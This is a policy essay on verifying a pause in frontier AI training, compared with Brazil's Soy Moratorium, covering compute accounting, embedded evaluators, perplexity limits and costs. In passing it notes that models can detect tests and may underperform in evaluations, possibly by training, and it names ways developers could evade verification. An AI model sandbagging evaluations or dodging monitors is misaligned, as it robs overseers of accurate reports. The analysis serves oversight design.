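Outsiders probably couldn't tell unless the company let them in. Satellite pictures and power records show where a data centre is and roughly how many chips it could hold, but not whether the chips are training a new model or serving users. Someone with inside access could find out, and in 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began giving outside evaluators that sort of access. But the companies can still keep much of the evidence from the public, and developers haven't agreed on what would break a pause.

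### How the soy traders caught farmers

The Soy Moratorium's monitoring worked roughly like this:

1. The traders set a cut-off date. If forest stood on a plot that day and soy grew there later, the farm had broken the pact.
2. Brazil's space agency mapped new clearings in the Amazon from satellite images every year and published the maps for free.
3. Clearing forest didn't break the pact by itself, so analysts had to find out what grew there afterwards. In the early years, crews flew over suspect plots and visited some of them. Later, analysts could mostly recognise soy from satellite images, because a soy field greens and yellows on a different schedule from pasture.
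4. Analysts laid the field over the public land registry, in which owners file the boundaries of their properties, to see whose it was.
5. Every year, the group that ran the pact gave the traders a list of farms to exclude. Outside auditors checked the traders' purchases against it.

The monitoring system had gaps. For years it skipped clearings smaller than 25 hectares and municipalities that grew little soy. Farm owners drew their own boundaries in the registry, and a middleman could mix beans from an excluded farm with other beans. Still, Heilmayr's comparison showed that the threat of exclusion worked where farms were both monitored and registered.

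The cutoff left little to argue about, since a plot either had forest on it in July 2008 or didn't. The satellite data came from a government agency, not from Greenpeace or Cargill, and anyone could download and check it. Farmers couldn't block its collection. The monitoring identified individual farms, so traders knew which ones to refuse to buy from.

### What shows from outside a data centre

| Step | Soy | AI |
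|---|---|---|
| Draw the line | Forest standing on a certain day | No agreed line yet |
| Collect public data | Free yearly maps of clearing | Pictures of buildings, power and building permits |
| See what goes on there | Soy looks different from pasture | Training and serving users look much alike |
| Find out who is responsible | Land registry | Easy, except where developers rent chips |
| Name the offender | List of farms | A handful of famous companies |

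The last two steps would be easier for AI than they were for soy. Frontier developers such as OpenAI are well known, so outsiders wouldn't need a registry to identify one that broke a pause.

Outsiders can only roughly estimate how many chips a data center is running. Satellite pictures show the halls, the cooling equipment and the substation, and permits often give the size of the power connection. An Nvidia H100 chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling and other equipment, so a 100-megawatt site could run around 70,000 of them. The actual number could be different because the owner may have installed newer chips or left a hall empty.

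It is much harder to see what the chips are doing. Electricity use might distinguish training from serving users, because user demand rises and falls over the day, while a large training run keeps thousands of chips working in step for weeks. But Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think it would be difficult to classify chips' work by power use if the operator had a motive to disguise it. Reinforcement learning makes the two even harder to tell apart, because producing practice answers for software to mark is nearly the same work as answering users.

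### Checks that need the company's help

Scher and Thiergart wrote for governments that want to check on each other, but many of their methods would also work for a pact among companies. The first step is to locate the chips. Inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. Or a chip could prove its location by answering signals from servers around the world. Signals take time to travel, so a very quick reply shows that the chip is close to the server. This avoids the need for a visit, but someone who extracted the chip's secret key could fake the reply.

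The next step is compute accounting, in which an operator records every job its chips run and then shows that too few chip-hours are left over for a forbidden training run. Suppose an operator has 100,000 H100s, which provide 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. At the efficiency developers typically get, that is about enough for one training run of 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, a common threshold in AI regulation. If the operator can prove how it used 60 million of those hours, the other 12 million would be enough for only about a sixth of such a run.

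To check the records, a verifier could use a data centre that both sides trust to rerun a sample of the jobs and see whether the results match. Building one that rival companies trust with their secrets would be difficult. The leftover hours are also a concern, because they add up to a full run in six months. A run of 10²⁵ operations needs only about 7 million hours, which would fit into one month's leftover hours.

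Chip-based measures would depend less on trust. One is to limit how much data can flow between groups of chips. Chips training a large model together must constantly exchange huge amounts of data, whereas a group that answers users only has to send out text. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast links to each other and a very slow link to everything else. This would need only small changes to existing technology, and the verifier would not have to see any of the company's code. Another proposal is to put a tamper-proof processor beside each AI chip to save snapshots of the chip's memory, which a verifier could compare with the job the company declared. Scher and Thiergart thought that engineers could design and test one version in under two years, but that most of the methods they studied would need years of development.

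Both kinds of check fail if the company has chips that nobody knows about. It could also split a training run among several smaller sites of, say, 5,000 chips each, which gets easier as methods for training across distant data centres improve.

A company may find it harder to keep its employees quiet than to hide its chips. Aaron Scher's later paper, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), lists 28 possible checks. He ranks whistleblowers and intelligence gathering as probably the best ways to find a secret project. He suggests rewarding informants as a US financial regulator does. It offers them 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. He also suggests having at least five employees from different parts of a company regularly sign a statement that no forbidden work is going on. This would cost little, though Scher thinks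 a highly competent cheater could get around it.

Informants can report only what they know about and recognise as a violation, and at present a voluntary pact could offer them little protection. The pact's members also could not issue search warrants, run sting operations or tap phones, which are all on Scher's list. They would have to rely on milder checks such as interviews, records, auditors and software that scans a company's code for forbidden work. These checks might be enough for a company like OpenAI or Anthropic, which could not easily hide its existence and would have a lot to lose from a public scandal, but they would be nearly useless against a secret government project.

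### Research that needs few chips

A company could stop all its large training runs and still make progress. Scher cites a study of the technical improvements behind two large models, Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3. Researchers had developed about half of them with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. Eight chips fit in a single server, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every such cluster in the world. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's proposed treaty would allow up to 16 unmonitored H100s, so its chip limit would not catch research this small.

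Many ideas that work on a small model don't work as well on a large one, so researchers have to test them at a larger scale. Verifiers who missed the small experiments could then read the code for every large training run and look for methods that nobody was using before the pause. A company might still discover better methods in secret, but it couldn't easily use them on monitored chips.

AI is likely to make this problem worse. Research that a pause forbids currently takes skilled people, perhaps tens of thousands worldwide, and any of them might talk. Once AI systems can do the research themselves, a secret project needs only chips, and there may be nobody left who could report it.

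A voluntary pause might be more realistic if it explicitly allowed small-scale research. The pact would then be easier to verify, but it would restrain AI progress less, since developers could improve their methods during the pause.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Amodei's September plan began with outside evaluators embedded in each company, an old idea in other industries. Scher notes that regulators have kept full-time inspectors at every US nuclear power plant since 1978.

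Six staff of METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests frontier models, have access like that of Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can insist on narrow redactions. It announced this arrangement in *An update on independent evaluators* in October 2026 and compared it to having examiners work inside large banks. Anthropic's other evaluators see less and have more limited rights to publish.

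OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It signed agreements with four organisations that study how AI models behave: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

Outside evaluators could miss a breach of the pause or report it too late. An evaluator who had agreed to study how models behave in tests might never see the training schedule. If a company broke the pause in March, a report in September could come after it had finished the model. AI companies also chose to let their evaluators in and could presumably end that access, whereas a nuclear plant can't send government inspectors away. Ending access during a pause would look suspicious, though.

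In November, METR published the first big result of its work at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, only free use of Anthropic's models for the work.

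METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it said that 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise it. Its main evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one number. Scores on that index had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, but the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. METR guessed that AI itself caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration.

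If people with this much access can't tell whether progress has sped up by a third or tripled, a pact limiting the *rate* of progress would be very hard to enforce. A pause would be simpler to check, because an evaluator who can see what is running on the company's chips doesn't need a statistical model to notice that a large training run has started.

The access revealed something the public could not have known. In August, Anthropic said in its published risk report that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version, where its central estimate was just under two and it called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated from numbers in the private report that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section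 in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but said those models might already have crossed an early warning threshold Anthropic had set for itself.

The public still has to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers speed up. METR could still publish its main conclusions freely, disclose that evidence had been redacted, and list in general terms the important evidence it could not discuss.

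Anthropic's reason is hard to dismiss, because publishing its best training methods would do little to slow the industry. But the secrecy makes AI harder to check than soy. Greenpeace, a trader or a farmer could download the satellite maps and repeat the analysis, but no rival developer can repeat METR's. OpenAI and Anthropic would each have to trust what METR reported about the other. That may be easier if the same evaluator works inside both companies, and easier still if it only has to report whether a forbidden training run took place, since that would reveal few trade secrets.

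### What would count as a violation?

An evaluator also needs a rule to check. The policy writer Anton Leicht complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026) that "no one knows" what pacing means or how to put it into practice. Most proposals limit one of three things: the computing that goes into a model, what the finished model can do, or how well it predicts text.

**Compute.** A limit on training compute is the easiest kind to check, and an auditor can check it during a run. But developers keep learning to do more with less compute. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said on 4 December that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that had advanced the frontier. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, he said that a threshold of 10²⁶ alone could miss quite capable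 models. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ for regulation.

*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, called this bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring compute. A reply pointed out that McCandlish had said "most", so Anthropic's very strongest models may have used more. Either way, a pact would have to keep lowering its compute limit as methods improved, and developers would argue over every revision.

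**Ability.** A limit on what a model can do is closer to what people worry about, but a test stops tracking progress once models score near its maximum. Understanding AI describes how this happened to MMLU, a set of exam questions that was once a standard measure. GPT-3 scored 43.9 percent in 2020 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2 percent in 2025, which left little room for improvement because about 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors. The Epoch index partly avoids this problem by combining many tests.

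Models have also become better at detecting when someone is testing them, and Scher warns that existing tests don't account for this well. A model might do worse in a test than in use, perhaps because the company trained it to. And testing a finished model could reveal a breach only after the company had done the training that the pause was supposed to prevent.

**Perplexity.** OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity as a third measure on 22 November in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Eight days later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested it as a measure when they called for limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. Pachocki wants developers to agree on a limit and not cross it until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. They would then set the next one.

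Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text that it has not seen before. The model reads the text piece by piece and gives a probability to every possible next piece (called a token, usually a word or part of one). The score depends on the probability it gave to the token that actually came next:

log-perplexity = average of −ln(probability of the actual next token)

Suppose the next two words are "heavy rain". An older model gives "heavy" a probability of 1/2 and then "rain" a probability of 1/4, so its log-perplexity is (0.69 + 1.39) / 2 = 1.04. A newer model gives each word a probability of 1/2, so its log-perplexity is 0.69. Perplexity is *e* raised to the log-perplexity, which is about 2.8 for the older model and 2 for the newer. A perplexity of 2 is roughly equivalent to choosing between two equally likely words.

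These made-up scores are close to the real ones. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 on OpenAI's test text and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model that scored about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at scores of 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be.

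The measure's advantages are that it is a single number, it doesn't hit a ceiling as quickly as an exam does, and it falls when a developer finds a better pretraining method, even if the developer uses no more chips. A METR employee quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) preferred it to measuring compute for that last reason, but doubted that it was exactly the right measure.

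### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but he had three objections to a limit based on this one.

First, perplexity covers only pretraining, not the reinforcement learning that follows. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figures for four OpenAI models. "Loss" here means log-perplexity, and the last column uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch index.

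| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

The first three models have nearly the same loss but very different abilities. A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable. The history of OpenAI's models supports Kaplan here. Don't Worry About the Vase observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart, differ little in perplexity. If developers had agreed in 2023 not to go much below GPT-4's score, OpenAI could still have released nearly everything it released until late 2025.

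His second objection is that a company could cheat. A company under a limit would want its model to look worse at predicting text than it is, and Kaplan thinks it could arrange this with almost no sacrifice by changing how it trains. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the absurd example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It gives zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its perplexity on such text is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would spot that trick, but catching subtler ones would require auditors who can read the company's training code and data, and even they might not agree on what was a trick and what was an honest change of method.

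Even if companies report honestly, their models are hard to compare. Davidmanheim (2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*) points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which makes each token easier to predict. Anthropic's models would therefore look closer to the limit than they were. This is probably fixable. Larsen and his co-authors think a third party could easily put together a shared test text, and the third party could score models per character instead of per token.

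Kaplan's last objection seems the most serious. If a limit covers only perplexity, developers who can't improve pretraining will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of teaching models to behave in ways nobody intended. Anthropic has thousands of practice environments for reinforcement learning, and 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) reports the company's evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic both halted some reinforcement learning in August because of such incidents.

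Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* compares downloadable models that have the same perplexity. Their capability scores still rose about half as fast as those of the best downloadable models overall. If the same held for the leading companies, which Ivanov thinks is far from certain, such a limit could at most halve the speed of progress. Larsen and his co-authors also warn that better training methods would pile up unused, and a company that broke the limit could catch up quickly. They would still accept the limit, because it would gain some time and developers could improve the rule later.

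Kaplan would rather track several things at once: the finished model's ability, whether it can evade the systems that monitor it, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Embedded auditors would check the numbers. This would be harder to get round than a single limit, but it would leave more to judgement. METR's range for Anthropic's acceleration is wide, which suggests that two honest auditors could reach very different figures.

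### A cut-off date for models

All of these limits allow some training to continue, so they suit pacing better than a pause. A pause could follow the soy traders' rule more closely by using a cut-off date. On that date, each developer would register a digital fingerprint for every model it had. The fingerprint is a short code that changes if anyone alters the model. Evaluators could later compare the fingerprints of the models in use with the register, and the company would have to explain any that were missing from it.

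Scher considers a similar scheme, in which AI chips would run only models on an approved list. He thinks this would be hard to build into the chips, and notes that similar locks on films and music have a poor record. With evaluators on site, a simpler version might be enough for a handful of companies. It would detect a new model the company was using, but not one it had trained and stored for later, so someone would still have to account for the chips.

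The rule would also forbid the retraining that developers regularly do to fix faults, including dangerous ones, because every fix changes the fingerprint. A pact would have to allow some of these changes, and an evaluator would have to decide whether a model made safer had also become more capable.

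## What would holding back cost an AI company?

If a developer the size of Anthropic stopped training for three months while its rivals carried on, it could plausibly lose more than $20 billion in revenue over the following year, mostly because customers would move to better models. If all the leading developers stopped together, each would probably lose much less but would still have to pay for chips it couldn't fully use. The soy pact cost its members very little by comparison.

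### Soy farmers had land to spare

By 2015 the Amazon had enough suitable, already cleared land for its soy area to grow by 600 percent, according to Tyrrell (2015), *Study shows Brazil's soy moratorium still needed to preserve Amazon*. A farmer who wanted to plant more soy could buy or rent old cattle pasture instead of clearing forest. Few farmers broke the pact, so the traders had little soy to replace.

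The cost fell mainly on people who owned forest and wanted to turn it into soy fields. Under the Forest Code, someone with 1,000 hectares of Amazon forest could legally clear 200, but the traders in the pact would not buy soy grown on the cleared land. Most established soy farmers had no legal right to clear more forest anyway, because only 2 percent of them had kept as much as the law required.

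The landowners who did lose out got no payment from the traders for keeping their forest standing. Farmers' associations came to resent the pact as a ban on something legal, imposed by companies that bore little of the cost, and politicians in Mato Grosso eventually took their side.

For AI developers, the closest equivalent to soy growers' spare cleared land is the work that existing models could do but don't yet. During a pause, a developer could keep finding new customers and uses for its existing models. But soy from old pasture sells for the same price as soy from newly cleared forest, whereas an existing model loses much of its value when a rival releases a better one.

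### Revenue from new models

Sales depend heavily on new models. In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI's revenue jumped as customers adopted its newer models, while Anthropic's growth slowed when customers were less impressed with its new models. Anthropic still reported more revenue, $16.8 billion against OpenAI's $10 billion. According to the Chinese news report *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (金融界, 2026), the totals aren't directly comparable because Anthropic counts all sales made through cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its share of some of them.

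Customers can also leave quickly. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that Anthropic's business customers mostly pay for what they use, and many can cut their use or leave with little or no notice. In June, customers had committed to about $10.8 billion of future purchases, which is less than Anthropic sold in the second quarter.

*Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors its success depends largely on developing the best frontier models. Mowshowitz thinks the same filing shows that Anthropic's core business plan is recursive self-improvement, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. A pause would stop the work that Anthropic says its success largely depends on.

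### Chips that developers have already promised to pay for

According to Kahn, Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development in the first half of 2026, compared with $2.4 billion on serving customers. A pause would therefore restrict the activity that uses most of its computing budget.

Anthropic could save only a small part of a suspended project's budget, less than companies usually can, because it has signed long contracts for computing. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, counts $630 billion in seven contracts. Anthropic can't cancel 70 percent of that amount, so it would have to pay $441 billion even if it didn't use the computing. That is about six and a half years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Kahn's total, which includes leases on chips, is as much as $750 billion.

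These payments are spread over years, so a few months' pause would waste only a small part of the money. But a longer pause could leave a developer unable to pay. Mills reports that if Anthropic missed certain obligations, it could default on other agreements too, have to repay debt early and lose access to some of its computing.

Anthropic could afford a short stop. It completed a share sale worth about $93.5 billion in November, on top of the cash it already held (Anthropic, 2026). A pause would be harder for OpenAI to afford. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the company had an operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter, more than its revenue. OpenAI needs investors to cover the gap, and during a pause it would be asking them for money while its next product was on hold.

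### Share prices, staff and a lost lead

*Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) values the company at $1.5 trillion at that price, more than 20 times its annual revenue at the third-quarter rate. Investors who pay that much are counting on years of rapid growth. If a pause made them doubt that growth and the shares fell by 10 percent, shareholders, many of them Anthropic staff, would lose $150 billion on paper, far more than the company would lose in sales over a few months.

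Staff might also leave. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) says that Anthropic's competitors offer top engineers eight- or nine-figure pay, and Anthropic lists the loss of key people among the risks to its business. A researcher who wants to work on the most capable models has less reason to stay at a company that has stopped training them. But some people leave because they think their employer is moving too fast, and a pause might help keep them.

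The developer's lead is the hardest loss to put a price on. If Anthropic's models are now improving twice as fast as they were before October 2025, as METR estimated, a three-month pause now forgoes as much progress as a six-month pause would have then. The gap with competitors might also keep growing after the pause, because developers use their best models to help build the next ones, and a developer that fell behind would have weaker models to use.

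### An illustration of a three-month stop

The example below illustrates how much it matters whether rivals stop too. It uses an imaginary developer about the size of Anthropic. The starting revenue is realistic, but the growth rates are guesses.

- The developer earns $17 billion in the quarter before the stop.
- Without a stop, its revenue would grow by 20 percent a quarter, less than half of Anthropic's growth in the third quarter of 2026.
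- If it stops alone, its revenue falls by 10 percent during the stop because customers move to rivals' newer models.
- If every rival stops too, its revenue still grows by 10 percent during the stop, because customers find more uses for existing models.
- After three months, growth returns to 20 percent a quarter, but the developer doesn't make up the lost ground.

| | Revenue during the three months | Revenue over the year | Lost over the year |
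|---|---|---|---|
| No stop | $20.4 billion | $109.5 billion | – |
| Stops alone | $15.3 billion | $82.1 billion | $27.4 billion |
| All rivals stop too | $18.7 billion | $100.4 billion | $9.1 billion |

Serving customers costs Anthropic about 15 cents for each dollar of revenue, so the developer would save a little by serving fewer of them. That brings the loss down to about $23 billion if it stops alone and $8 billion if everyone stops.

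A developer would lose more by stopping alone than by stopping with all its competitors, entirely because customers could leave for a better model. If every developer stopped, each would lose only the extra sales that its own next model would have brought. The training stops of 2026 were too short to show how many customers would leave a developer that stopped alone.

Some costs would remain even if everyone stopped. A developer with bills like Anthropic's would spend roughly $5 billion on computing for research in those three months. It would have spent that money anyway, but it would get less for it. It could use some of the chips to serve more customers or do safety research. If it had stopped alone, it could also have rented spare chips to its rivals, although that would have helped them train faster. Spare chips would be worth less if everyone had them. Interest on debt would still be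 due, and investors might value the whole industry lower.

### What companies have given up so far

OpenAI's decision not to sell shares to the public in 2026 may be the largest financial step that a developer has publicly linked to safety. Ma (2026) reported in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* that Altman called it an "ill-advised moment" to go public. Garfinkle (2026) reported in *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027* that market conditions were not the reason.

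But OpenAI only delayed getting the money, and by November it was raising funds privately. The delay may also have suited it for other reasons. Landymore reports that in October OpenAI put its annualized revenue at about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier. The lower figure would have been more awkward if OpenAI had just sold shares to the public.

Anthropic went ahead with its own share sale two months after Dario Amodei called for a slower pace. Karpf, who thinks the concern is genuine, wrote before the sale that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". Anthropic announced the delay to its next model ten days after the sale closed.

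Both companies have also spent money and staff time on safety. Nolan reported, when Anthropic disclosed its August training stop, that the company had moved about 150 product engineers to security work starting in April. She described the two companies as competing to look the most concerned about safety without slowing so much that they lost customers. So far, developers have accepted delays of weeks, and none has knowingly let a rival get far ahead.

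### Anthropic's promise to stop

Anthropic once went further than this, promising to pause training if its safety measures could not keep up, even if its competitors did not pause. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, sets out how the company will manage catastrophic risks. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, Anthropic said its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" in that situation.

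On 24 February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped that commitment. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the company did not weaken any safeguards it already had. Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons for the change:

- Tests often couldn't show whether a model had become dangerous enough to trigger the stricter rules. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge. Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low, but it couldn't prove that it was high either, which made it harder to persuade others to act.
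- The US government had become more interested in competitiveness and growth than in AI safety.
- One company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards. RAND, a research organisation, had said that it was not yet possible to protect a model against the most capable state hackers, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

Anthropic also argues more generally, in the policy itself, that if a careful developer paused and others didn't, the least careful ones would set the pace and the careful one could no longer do safety research at the frontier. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive as saying that it made no sense to make such commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead".

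The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July still commits the company to a delay in two situations. Both involve "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost or double the speed of AI progress.

1. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong case that the catastrophic risk is contained. It may stop waiting if it no longer has a significant lead.
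2. If all competitors with such models can make a strong case that theirs are safe, Anthropic will delay until its own safety measures are at least as good.

In the first situation, Anthropic is willing to use up its lead but not to fall behind. The second is closer to a pact, but it depends on rivals having good safety measures rather than on their pausing. Anthropic has therefore not promised to pause if everyone else does. In April it added that it might also consider pausing in other situations, and by July it said it would "strongly consider" this.

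Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some concluded developers' safety promises were worthless. That conclusion seems too strong, since Anthropic halted some training later the same year without the old promise. But it withdrew the promise before keeping it would have meant pausing while less careful rivals advanced. A campaign that won a similar promise from one company could easily lose it in the same way.

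### Would a slower pace cost much?

Perhaps the cost looks large only because the industry is growing so fast. Berkowitz suggested in September that the choice might be between "historic riches and slightly less historic riches". If METR is right, Anthropic could halve its rate of progress and still improve its models as fast as it did for most of 2024 and 2025, when the business was already growing very quickly. This is a good argument for companies slowing down together, but a weaker one for a company slowing down alone, because customers compare its models with what rivals are selling now.

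A serious accident could also cost far more than a pause. Anthropic warned investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Accidents so far have cost much less. OpenAI's sales kept growing after the Hugging Face break-in, so managers could reasonably conclude that customers forgive small accidents, but they can learn little from that about how a big one would turn out.

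The earlier illustration gives a rough idea of when a pause would pay for itself. Stopping together cost the developer about 8 percent of its revenue. If its revenue stayed that much lower permanently, the pause would be worthwhile on commercial grounds alone only if it cut the chance of an accident that destroyed the company by about 8 percentage points. If revenue recovered after a year, the $8 billion loss would be about half a percent of Anthropic's value at its share sale, and a cut of about half a percentage point would be enough. Counting the harm to everyone else would make the case for a pause much stronger, but the company would not bear most of that harm.

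A developer that paused by itself would lose customers to its rivals and still be exposed to their accidents. Anthropic warned in its filing that a serious incident involving any company's frontier AI could affect its business even if its own models were not to blame (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*).

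## Would companies outside the agreement undo it?

If all the leading American developers paused for two or three months, companies outside the agreement probably wouldn't undo it, because Chinese models are about seven months behind, by one 2026 estimate. They probably would undo a pause of a year or more, unless China's developers paused too. A big American developer that stayed outside the agreement would be a more immediate problem, since it might not be behind at all.

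### Forest adds up, but safety may not

The few soy buyers outside the Moratorium could do only limited damage because its members bought about 90 percent of the Amazon's soy. Each hectare the members saved also still had value, even if someone else cleared another.

In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer sorted public goods by how people's contributions combine. For some goods, such as forest, contributions add up, so every protected hectare counts no matter who protects it. Others depend on the weakest link. Hirshleifer imagined a low-lying island where each resident builds the sea wall on their own land. The sea comes in over the lowest stretch, so one careless resident can flood everyone.

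AI can cause both kinds of harm. The harm from fraud, routine hacking and lost jobs roughly adds up across developers, so if those with 90 percent of the market held back, there would probably be less of each. Losing control of an AI system that can copy itself across the internet is closer to a weakest-link problem, because the damage could reach everyone, no matter who built the system. So is a model that could help someone make a pandemic virus, especially an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), because its developer can't take it back.

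The sea wall comparison is inexact because a careless developer that is years behind can't build the dangerous system. The risk depends on the least careful developer near the frontier. The number of developers may also matter. Suppose five developers each had an independent 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe this year. The chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 23 percent. If four paused, it would fall to 5 percent, so the pause would remove most of the danger despite the holdout. But if the danger lies in the technology itself, and whoever first reaches a certain ability loses control, the pause would only change which developer got there first.

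Anton Leicht seems closer to the second view. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026), he says that if even one major developer defects, "we still face almost as much risk".

### Where the palm oil went

Palm oil that violated No Deforestation, No Peat, No Exploitation (NDPE) policies was still sold to buyers that had no such policy. If Wilmar dropped a plantation company for clearing forest, the company could look for a refiner without an NDPE policy. By ten Kate and colleagues' figures, such refiners held 17 percent of refining capacity in Indonesia and Malaysia in April 2020.

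The policies could still do some good. Refiners without a policy had limited capacity, so most growers needed at least one customer with one. Any forest that a grower left alone for that reason was a gain. The size of the gain is unclear, because Stigler and colleagues found that growers outside the pledges reduced their clearing by about as much as those inside them.

An AI pact would have no similar limit on leakage. A single developer outside it could train the one model that mattered, and if it published the model, others could make unlimited copies. A brand campaign would also have little influence over a developer that gives its models away, because people who download a free model aren't customers it can lose.

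### How far behind the followers are

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) cites a 2026 estimate that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. But ABC News reported in September 2026 that, by some measures, Chinese models were just as capable as advanced American ones (*Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*). American developers' real lead may be longer than comparisons of released models suggest, because these leave out models they have trained but not released.

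A simple calculation shows how long a lead would last. A follower that is *L* months behind has *L* months of the leader's work left to do. If it does that work at a fraction *r* of the leader's former pace, it catches a leader that has stopped after

*L* / *r* months

| Months behind | Follower matches the leader's former pace (*r* = 1) | Follower goes half as fast (*r* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 months | 6 months |
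| 7 | 7 months | 14 months |

If the gap is seven months, Finke's figure, American developers could all pause for three months and still be ahead at the end. After a year-long pause, they would be ahead only if the follower had moved at half pace. The three-month row is for a much smaller gap. In that case, a follower at full pace would catch up by the end of a three-month pause, and a follower at either pace would be ahead after a year.

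The follower may well progress more slowly than the leader. METR thinks AI itself caused most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic, and a developer with weaker models and fewer chips (partly because of export controls) would get less help from AI, though that help would increase as its models improved.

An American developer that refused to pause would need no time to catch up if it was as advanced as the others when they stopped. The heads of the four biggest American developers endorsed pacing in September, but Leicht pointed out days later that not all of the industry supported it.

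### When the leader stops, there is less to copy

In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), economist Li Gan of Texas A&M University drops the assumption that a follower advances at a steady pace. In his model, the follower advances partly through its own research and partly by copying what the leader has already worked out. Copying closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so the follower gains less from it as the gap shrinks.

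Suppose a follower is 30 steps behind and advances 5 steps a month, 1 from its own research and 4 from copying. That puts it six months behind. Then the leader stops. Once the follower has closed half the gap, copying adds only 2 steps a month, and its speed has dropped from 5 to 3. Near the end it has almost nothing left to copy and moves at little more than 1. Gan's formula gives the total time, where *G* is the gap at the start, *a* is the follower's own research per month and *d* is the share of the gap it closes by copying each month:

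catch-up time = (1/*d*) × ln(1 + *dG*/*a*)

Here *d* is 4/30, and the answer is about twelve months instead of six. In terms of the earlier calculation, the follower's *r* starts at 1 but averages only 0.5.

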